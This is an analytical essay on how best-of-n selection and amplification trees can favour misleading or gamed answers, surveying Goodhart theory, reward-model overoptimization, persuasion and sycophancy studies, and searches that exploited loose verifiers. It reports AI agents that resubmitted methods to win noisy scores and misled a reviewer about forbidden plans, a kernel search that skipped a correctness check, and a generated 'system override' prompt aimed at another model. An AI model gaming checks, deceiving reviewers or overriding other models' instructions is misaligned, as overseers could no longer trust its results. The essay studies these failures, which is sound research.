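The result for normal errors depends on large errors becoming rare very quickly. About one draw in 740 from a normal distribution lands more than three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in a billion lands more than six above. A very high score is therefore more likely to combine a good answer with a lucky error than to come from an enormous error alone.

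Errors with a *heavy tail* behave differently. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. City sizes and financial returns are common examples. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of the two quantities is very large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It examines how the average value of answers scoring at least t changes as t rises. If value V and error E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average value returns to that of an unselected answer, because selection ends up raising only the error. If E has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit.

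A made-up example shows how adding candidates can first improve the winner and then undo the gain. Suppose the drafts' values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator rates 99% of drafts correctly. He overrates the other 1% by at least 1, and the chance that he overrates one of these by more than x is 1/x³. With ten candidates, usually none is overrated, and the winner's value averages about 1.5. A hundred candidates include one overrated draft on average, but it usually loses to the best of the others, so the winner is better still. Among 100 million candidates, about a million are overrated. The best correctly rated draft has a value of about 5.7, but the largest error is typically more than 100. With an error that large, the draft's value makes almost no difference to its score, so the winner is about as good as a draft picked at random.

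A copy who saw a score of 100 would probably suspect that something was wrong, but a copy who only ranks ten drafts doesn't see a score. Limiting scores to a range such as 0 to 10 would also rule out enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded scores among the ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. They warn that this creates a new error if true value has a heavy tail. Their example is a stock-trading program whose bounded reward would give it no incentive to avoid huge losses. Similarly, on a scale where the worst report gets a 0, a dam that costs too much might score almost as low as one that drowns a valley.

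Kwa and colleagues also tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and, with the larger one, 16,000 short texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme scores, and the best one they found scored 2.2, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.3. This is some evidence that the errors of these reward models have light tails. It is weaker evidence about rare exploits, because a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of containing an answer that occurs once in a million. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge covering only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

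Their results about average value also assume that error and value are independent, and they think real evaluators violate this. In one of their examples, the evaluator judges very good and very bad answers perfectly and makes normally distributed errors only on answers whose value is within one standard deviation of the average. His errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of value. But nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers that he happens to overrate, because these are much more common than extremely good answers. However many candidates he compares, the winner's value will hardly exceed one standard deviation above the average.

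In the dam example, leaving out the old river records raised a section's score and lowered its value, so the error and the value were connected. If scores and values are jointly normal with correlation r, the winner's expected value is r·m_N standard deviations above the average draft. With r = −0.1, the winner among ten flood sections is on average 0.15 standard deviations worse than the average draft, and the winner among 100 million is 0.57 worse. The harm from this kind of faulty standard is small in a single choice but grows with every level of the tree.

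### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Ten copies can judge a draft instead of one, then vote or average their scores. This works well against mistakes the copies make independently, but less well against the many mistakes that copies of one person share.

Suppose a sound draft has a 90% chance of getting a copy's approval and a flawed one has a 10% chance. One approval then multiplies the odds that the draft is sound by 9. If ten copies judge independently and all approve, the odds are multiplied by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If they all react the same way to the same draft, the other nine approvals add nothing and the factor is still 9.

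Real copies are somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies' errors about the same answer. Averaging k copies reduces the error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.8, ten copies are worth 1.2 independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.25. Even with ρ = 0.2, a million copies are worth only five.

Selection weakens the evidence further. An answer near the top of a tree has already appealed to copies at every level below, so we should expect another copy to approve of it whether or not it is sound. The answers that reach the top also tend to resemble each other. If an exploit occurs in one draft in a million, and each of the ten answers at the top of an eight-level tree was selected from ten million drafts, the chance that all ten are exploits is about 99.95%. If these exploits all favour the same conclusion,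 the top copy sees ten separately written reports that agree and has no sound report to compare them with, so an honest person in his position would feel very confident.

Agreement among the copies can be good evidence if a mistake in one wouldn't appear in another. This may be the case when they worked from different records or checked the draft by different methods. The number of copies alone is a poor measure of how independent their mistakes are.

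### How much searching it takes to find an attack

How many candidates a tree can safely compare depends on how rare the dangerous ones are, and Christiano proposed a way to measure this. An *attack*, in his usage, is a sequence of messages that makes an otherwise cooperative agent stop cooperating. He imagines asking someone for a random query, meaning anything one could ask through a text channel, produced by any method that isn't actively malicious. One such method is to take another random query and pick a question that comes up in the course of answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces query Q, the complexity of Q is

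k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. The complexity of an attack is therefore roughly the number of bits of selection someone needs to find it. Christiano was sure this definition wasn't right in detail and expected a better one to replace it.

He then asked how complex the simplest attack is on a person such as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who is familiar with all the known problems. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) not containing an attack, and fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

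These are guesses, but a test could cover the lower one, though not 10³⁰. Someone who writes a query every thirty seconds for forty hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspected that mild selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so the team's search could be as thorough as 100 million random queries. He would have been surprised if the team found an attack on a careful overseer.

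Eight levels of best-of-ten compare 10⁸ candidates, the upper limit of the range in which Christiano felt safe. cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion people has nine levels and goes slightly beyond that limit. To compare 10³⁰ candidates, a tree would need thirty levels and an impossible number of copies, but distillation might get some of the way there with fewer copies. If a model learns to reproduce the winners of one round and developers then choose the best of ten answers from the new model, two rounds select about as strongly as best-of-100, and thirty rounds about as strongly as best-of-10³⁰. This assumes perfect distillation. In practice, a model can't learn from an answer that was never sampled, so the calculation fits general habits, such as a reassuring tone, better than a particular rare argument.

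Selection makes a rare attack more likely to reach the person who decides, even if the copies at the bottom read the same messages. Suppose one query in a billion is an attack. If a billion copies each receive a random query, about one of them stops cooperating, and the rest of the tree can probably cope. If the tree instead compares a billion candidates and an attack wins every contest, there is a 63% chance that the top copy receives one.

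A search that learns from its failures can also find a complex query in far fewer tries than its complexity suggests. Suppose an exploit requires twenty particular choices of wording, each between two options. Random drafting finds it about once in a million tries, so the exploit has a complexity of twenty bits. A drafter who revises one choice at a time, and whose reviewer rates drafts slightly higher for each correct choice, needs at most forty tries. Christiano's figure of 10⁸ applies to random queries, but a tree in which copies revise their drafts could reach the same complexity after a few dozen rounds of comments.

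His figures are also about attacks, and a manipulative answer may be much easier to find than an attack. The section writer who chose the tidy flood estimate was cooperating throughout, and that tree selected from only 250 flood estimates, which is less than eight bits of selection.

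## Experiments in which picking among samples favoured misleading answers

In theory, a flawed evaluator can turn a search among honest answers into a search for misleading ones. Many researchers have got AI systems to mislead people or other models, but most of their results are weak evidence about a tree of honest copies, because the researchers asked the systems to persuade or rewarded them for it.

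The most important evidence comes from experiments in which nobody trained or told the generator (the model that writes the candidate answers) to fool the judge. If the chosen answers in these experiments get worse as the judge compares more candidates, selection is the cause. When researchers asked the generator to be persuasive, a misleading winner may show only that the model followed its instructions, and honest copies might never write such an answer.

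An experiment that fails this test can still be useful if it varies only the amount of selection. Suppose researchers tell a model to defend a wrong answer, and a judge sees either its first draft or the best of sixteen. The instructions are the same in both cases, so if the best of sixteen persuades the judge more often, the difference comes from selection. But a model told to defend a wrong answer probably puts more misleading material in its drafts than a model trying to help would.

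### Reward models as judges

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to compare a judge's scores with the truth over a very large number of answers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to an instruction, one of the smaller reward models picked the answer it scored highest, and the gold model graded that answer.

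As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. It followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over an unselected answer, d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

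Suppose the peak is at n = 100. By the formula, a tree with four levels of best-of-ten would keep 74% of the largest possible gain, and a tree with six levels would keep 22%. With eight levels, the result would be worse than an unselected answer. The six- and eight-level results are well beyond the range anyone tested, which ended at 60,000 candidates, fewer than the 100,000 in a five-level tree.

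This experiment passes the test because the generator had learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose. They also tried a generator five times as large. It wrote better answers from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. They attribute the decline after the peak mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers usually won may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

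The experiment is weaker evidence about misleading answers because no person read the selected answers. The gold model may also share faults with the models that learned from it, so true quality could have fallen sooner than the gold model's grades did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M used to train the judge, up to 300,000, and found that the gain grows roughly as

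√min(log M, K),

where K is the divergence. More searching therefore helps only as long as the judge has learned from enough comparisons. Each level of best-of-ten adds about 2.3 nats, so the training data would have to grow at least tenfold per level for the gain to keep growing. Few developers could keep that up for eight levels. The formula limits the gain but doesn't settle whether quality levels off or falls once the search outgrows the data.

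A fall is only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a paper from 2025, lists four ways that true quality can respond to stronger selection: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when a fall can happen. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers that the judge places at rank u, from 0 to 1. The average quality of the winner among N candidates is then

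V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If Q never falls as u rises, V never falls as N rises. For best-of-n to do harm, the judge has to go wrong near the top of its own ranking. With N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of answers, so a judge can be good on average and bad where it matters. In one of the paper's simulations, a judge with a ranking accuracy of 83% still made the results worse as N grew.

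Gui and colleagues rarely found such failures with real answers. In public collections with 32 answers per question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, they found failures only in programming. They also had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. When the reward models were given the question, picking from more answers never led to a statistically reliable decline in correctness. Without the question, one reward model's picks on the harder set were most often correct when it chose among four answers, and were correct about 6 percentage points less often when it chose among 256. This decline nearly vanished when the researchers put a placeholder in the question's place, so it seems to have come more from the unfamiliar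 format than from the missing information.

These generators were only trying to solve the problems, so the experiment passes the test, and its result is mostly reassuring. But it isn't conclusive even for easy mathematics. One of the two problem sets was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall on the same problems with ordinary best-of-n. Whether selection does harm apparently depends on details such as which reward model scores the samples.

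### Language models as judges

A judge can also lose most of the benefit of a search without making the answers worse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a language model as judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of different models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its picks improved on a random choice by only 21% as much as a perfect judge's would have.

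Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can score well on it by knowing that easy questions tend to get good answers, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to one question. Within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum. A copy that reads ten drafts side by side may therefore do considerably better than one that scores each out of ten.

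*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one flawed run at a time. Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a judge gets 90% of single comparisons right and its errors are independent, it will prefer the verified run to each of five flawed alternatives only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Still, a judge's accuracy on pairs can overstate how well it chooses among many candidates.

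### One model as author and judge

In a tree, copies of the same model both write and judge the answers, whereas the experiments above used separate reward models as judges. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment, in which one language model both improved essays and judged them.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One instance of the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. Another instance rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and varied whether each instance could see one previous round or three. That produced 92 series of essays for each model. They also recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities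 and had three of them grade each essay by the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than people did, although their scores for the originals had been roughly the same. By the last round, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores rose steadily. On depth, detail and style, people saw little improvement after the first rewrite, and sometimes a decline. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

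The experiment passes the test because the author's instructions were to improve the essay, with no mention of fooling anyone. It covers revision rather than best-of-n, because each round produced a single new essay and the author learned from comments instead of competing with other authors. The essays impressed only the model that judged them, and didn't mislead the people who read them.

To check whether this happened merely because a language model was judging, the researchers gave the essays to another instance of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of previous rounds, even if that meant seeing more, so their shared history apparently mattered more than the fact that they were the same model.

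This is encouraging for the basic tree, where every reviewer is a fresh copy. But nobody revised an essay to please the judge that hadn't seen the conversation, so its good judgement is weak evidence of how it would judge essays revised to please it. The comparison with different histories is better evidence, because there the author worked from the judge's comments. But it covers only 23 essays, and a gap too small to detect in that sample could matter after many levels of choosing.

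Pan and colleagues think the author and the judge fell for the same shortcuts because they were the same model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that even different models share many errors. In its main group of ten language-model judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, which came from several companies, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than 1.8 independent ones. Copies of a single model probably share even more of their errors.

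### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Other researchers have deliberately selected for persuasion. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judges couldn't read the story, but the models advising them could, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. In one arrangement, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two models debated, each defending a different answer.

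The researchers used best-of-n to make the speakers more persuasive. A model wrote several versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge had no access to the story, picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge.

With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy fell as n grew. Choosing among more drafts helped advisers who argued for the wrong answer more than it helped those who argued for the right one. The paper suggests this happened because developers had already trained the models to defend true answers well, which left more room for improvement in defending false ones. With the best of sixteen drafts, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 54% of the time, against 48% with no adviser. For human judges the figures were 78% and 60%. Judges therefore still did better with an adviser than without one, even though more selection made the advice less reliable. The fall in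 accuracy was shown only for the language-model judge, since people weren't tested at different values of n.

Strictly, this experiment fails the test, because the researchers told every adviser to persuade and told half of them to defend a falsehood. But the advisers had the same instructions at every value of n, so selection caused the decline along the curve. The experiment shows that a judge who picks convincing arguments can favour false ones if somebody is writing convincing arguments for false answers, which an honest copy would do only when sincerely mistaken.

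In debate, the result was the opposite. The researchers ran a tournament between twenty debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when arguing for the correct answer. In debates between copies of the same model, judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Accuracy reached 76% for language-model judges and 88% for people, again with the best of sixteen drafts.

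The debate result shows the effect of selection less clearly than the single-adviser curve, because the choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness most. It still makes it harder to defend the claim that choosing persuasive arguments generally lowers accuracy. Doing so lowered accuracy when the judge heard only one side, but seems to have raised it when an equally persuasive opponent could reply.

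Having many candidates doesn't necessarily give a tree the benefit of debate. If all ten drafts recommend the embankment, the copy who chooses among them is closer to a judge with one adviser. If one draft argues for the concrete dam instead, the copy may be able to use each draft to find faults in the others.

The advantage of debate may also depend on whether the judge lacks information or ability. Khan and colleagues used judges that had less information than the debaters but similar ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions and judges that were weaker than the models they were judging. Accuracy was only 49.2% with standard debate, but rose to 62.1% when the two models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their positions. The comparison varied the models'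 instructions, not the number of drafts, so it isn't evidence about selection. It suggests, though, that the gains from debate may not carry over to questions that are too hard for the judge.

### Choosing the reply that changes minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on selection for persuasion, and it used real people throughout. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's effect is how far it moved participants' ratings, compared with people who had no such conversation.

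In one part of the study, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers compared this with the same language model without the selection. They then used a model with web search to check the factual claims in the conversations, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

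For two open Llama models trained only for general conversation, selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but the loss of accuracy was small.

Selection had less effect on models that large developers had already trained extensively. Picking from twelve replies made no measurable difference to persuasion, and picking from twenty added 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to select from.

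Training on persuasive conversations need not have the same effect as selecting answers with a reward model. In the same study, the researchers trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Persuasion didn't measurably improve, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points.

The selected replies contained about 1.2 more factual claims per conversation, and across the whole study, conversations with more claims were more persuasive. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to help, since one model told to use made-up information made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. The reward model may have favoured replies with many factual claims, and so also selected less reliable ones. Similarly, in the flood estimates, the copies chose clear explanations and got bad data with them.

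As evidence about honest copies, the study has two weaknesses. All the models were told to persuade, and the reward model chose replies for their effect on opinion, while a copy in the tree tries to choose the best answer. The study's strength is that the instructions were the same with and without selection. Selection was also stronger than "best of twelve" suggests. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and choosing among twelve replies seven times can add up to about 11 nats of divergence. Choosing once among about 160,000 complete conversations would produce the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods of selection.

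### Judges who want a good answer

People who want a good answer may still reward a flattering one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) compared truthful corrections of common misconceptions with flattering answers that agreed with the user. Both people and the reward model behind one of Anthropic's assistants sometimes preferred the flattering answers. The researchers made these answers as strong as possible by picking the best of 4,096 samples, but they had told the generator to flatter. The experiment therefore shows that a flattering answer can be preferred to a truthful one, but not how often a generator trying to be honest would produce one.

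*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at choices between answers in three large preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Ordinary choices therefore seem to favour flattery only slightly, and not on every topic. A tree could still build up that slight advantage by choosing at many levels.

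Training goes further than choosing among samples because it changes what the model writes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human approval. They did not intend to make the models misleading, but people then accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where the reward was persuasion itself, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 steps of training. A tree that uses distillation would combine choosing and training.

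### The missing test on a tree

Nobody appears to have published a test of selection on an amplification tree. The closest experiment is self-refinement with one model as author and judge, but it has only two roles and five rounds of revision. Of the experiments in which people judged the winners, only the flattery experiment used more than twenty candidates per choice, and its generator had instructions to flatter. A search through twenty or even a few hundred candidates is also unlikely to find exploits that occur once in a million drafts, which become a danger only in much larger trees.

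Researchers could test this directly by giving copies of an ordinary model questions with known answers, asking them only to be helpful, and comparing accuracy across trees of increasing depth. As a control, they could run trees of the same size in which the copies choose at random. If accuracy fell with depth only where the copies chose the answers they liked best, selection would be the likely cause.

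## Searches over model outputs that gamed automatic checks

When a person or a language model judges answers, researchers can often show that the judge made a mistake but not exactly why. When the judge is a program, they can read its code and find the fault that let a bad answer win. Several large searches over language model outputs have produced answers that exploited such faults. How relevant these cases are to a tree of honest copies depends on whether the model that wrote the winning answer was trying to cheat, or whether ordinary attempts and selection were enough to produce it.

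### Mathematical objects and loose verifiers

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, on 67 mathematical problems. Most involve finding an object, such as a function or an arrangement of spheres, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. For each problem, the researchers supplied a scoring program, or verifier. In the usual set-up, a language model writes a search program, which runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore start a search in which ordinary code alone goes through millions of objects.

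The first problem they attempted asks for a function f that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. Its score is

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians already knew a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can score above 0.411. In this early experiment, the language model proposed functions directly, and a hand-written routine also scored thousands of simple variations of each. The verifier estimated the integrals numerically, which generally means calculating a function's value at many points and assuming it behaves reasonably in between. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because these estimates were inaccurate for it. For example, a function could have tall, thin spikes where the verifier samples the upper integral and stay low where it samples the lower one.

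This failure is easy to recognise because, by the theorem, any score above 0.411 has to be an error. A false score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery because it is below that limit.

Georgiev and his co-authors write that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the verifier can calculate it without estimating the function's values between sample points. The overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between one multiple of the step width and the next, so the verifier can find the minimum by checking a limited number of shifts.

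Terence Tao's blog post about the same project, *math discovery at scale* (2025), describes a simpler fault. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, so the verifier accepted distances that were equal to within a very small tolerance. AlphaEvolve soon returned polygons with many corners in almost the same place. For example, if eight corners form two tight clusters of four, each corner is at nearly the same distance from all four corners in the other cluster, so the polygon passes.

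A smaller tolerance wouldn't solve this. The distances from one corner to two others can differ by at most the distance between those two, so corners clustered tightly enough will pass at any tolerance above zero. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number), along with worst-case scoring wherever a measurement is uncertain.

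The team applied worst-case scoring to the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's path at separate moments, so a verifier that checked only those moments would miss a sofa that passed through a wall in between. The team's verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem.

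A check can safely allow small errors if a theorem shows that an exact solution exists nearby. The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The team accepted arrangements with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results could then show that an arrangement with no overlap exists nearby. They raised the best known number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593.

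Stricter checks can be slower. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast verifier they call leaky with a more reliable one that used exact fractions. A slower verifier scores fewer candidates on the same computing budget, so a developer may be tempted to use the leaky one for most of the search.

Georgiev and his co-authors call these results cheating, but they don't report the reasoning of the model calls behind them, so it's unclear whether any call was trying to fool a verifier. Selection alone could have produced the results. A routine that moves points at random and keeps whatever makes the distances more equal can end up with tight clusters, although it has no concept of cheating. The irregular functions may have come partly from the hand-written variations, which no model chose.

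One result from the same paper is harder to explain as an innocent attempt. In a logic puzzle, the evolved programs could put questions to a cheaper language model. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes a question that got a perfect score. It announced a system override, ordered the other model to drop its assigned personality and tell the truth, and asked where the prize was. Some model call apparently wrote this question to override the other model's instructions, though it may have treated that as a fair move in the puzzle. The question is a manipulative answer as well as a gamed one, because it worked by changing how a language model responded.

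Despite these exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Tao says designing verifiers without such loopholes took a lot of human work.

### Fast code that skipped the check

The Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct its claims after a similar failure. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. An evolutionary search kept kernels that passed a correctness check and ran fast. Sakana claimed that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code for the same operations.

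Outside readers tested the kernels, and one reported that a kernel slowed the work threefold. Sakana then acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. It said it had closed many such loopholes and would revise its paper.

A hole in a correctness check is especially dangerous when a search selects for speed, because a program that skips work runs faster. Sakana's correction doesn't show whether a model wrote the exploit knowingly. An ordinary bug could have the same effect. For example, a kernel might fail to write its output and still pass because the memory it should have filled already held the right answer from an earlier calculation. The search would then rank that kernel above every kernel that did the work.

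### Sampling until the tests pass

The simplest search with an automatic check is to keep asking for programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. The tests leave gaps, so some wrong programs pass. To count these, the researchers ran the passing programs on extended versions of the two collections, which have many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

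Suppose a sampled program is correct with probability c, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. If correct programs always pass, the chance of getting a correct program within K attempts is

c/(c+f) · [1 − (1−c−f)ᴷ].

With c = 20% and f = 5%, this chance rises from 20% for one attempt to about 75% for ten, and never exceeds 80%. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead, however many attempts the weaker model gets. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When weaker models' programs passed, they were more often wrong, and many of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

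More attempts can also make the result worse if wrong programs are penalized. The researchers gave one point for a correct program that passed the checks, subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. Even when they ignored the expense of computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero when the penalty was high.

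This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model faces 100 problems, gaining a point for each correct program and losing a point for each wrong one that passes the tests. On 80 easy problems, half of its programs are correct and the rest fail the tests. On the other 20, 1% of its programs are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 39 points on average. With up to seven attempts, it scores 76, because it solves nearly all the easy problems. With up to 200, it scores 68, because the extra attempts go almost entirely to the hard problems, where four out of five programs that pass are wrong.

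This is the clearest of these cases of selection without bad intent. Each program was an independent attempt at the problem, made without learning from earlier failures. The paper describes the wrong programs as exploiting the tests' limitations, but it offers no evidence that any model meant to do so. Ordinary mistakes explain the results, and the paper speculates that weaker models understand the problems less well.

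A pass-or-fail test also limits the damage more than a score does, because it treats all passing programs as equal. A wrong program that passes gains no advantage over a correct one, even if the same tests are run again at every level of a tree. In the AlphaEvolve experiment, by contrast, the irregular functions scored higher than any honest answer could, so a single one was enough to win.

Better tests would fix this, especially for the minority of problems that caused most of the errors. The researchers would have missed the faults if they had used the original tests both to choose the programs and to grade the result. In a tree, the copies might have to write the tests themselves, and a copy who forgets to handle an empty list in his program may also forget to test for one. Stroebl and his co-authors studied only tests written by people and left open what happens when language models write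 them.

### Automated researchers competing for a score

Some automated searches also record the models' reasoning, which can show intent directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the job of fixing faults such as flattery or deception in small language models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and train the small model for about half an hour, and then a separate program scored the result. The scores went on a shared leaderboard, and agents could build on each other's code.

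The score used three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the program measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, and then it took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method made no improvement on even a single benchmark, its total score was zero, however well it did on the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and a language model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts before training.

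Across the experiments, the agents produced 1,601 methods. The researchers had language models read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category.

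The agents' reasoning in these cases shows they knew they were seeking scores their methods hadn't earned, which an honest copy would not do. One agent described scoring as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that submitting again was rational. Another planned to vary its wording enough to defend a banned technique as something more general.

Because the score depends partly on chance, trying many honest methods can inflate the best result just as repeated submissions do. The researchers acknowledge that their best results are biased upwards because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were all equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the winner would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. An agent that cheated by submitting a single method 150 times would gain exactly as much, so the score can't be used to tell cheating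 from an honest search.

Luck doesn't explain most of the success in this project. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved on the untrained model in a benchmark the agents had never seen. Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method. However, Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitoring also relied on Claude models, including Opus 4.8 itself, which may have overlooked some of the same things as the agents.

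The search may have exploited a second fault without any agent intending it. A method failed the check on general abilities only if the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the untrained model's. The check tested instruction following with 200 questions, so a score could usually fall by 11 to 13 percentage points before the method failed. All ten winning methods lowered this score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall could have been chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent results would all be falls only about once in a thousand times.

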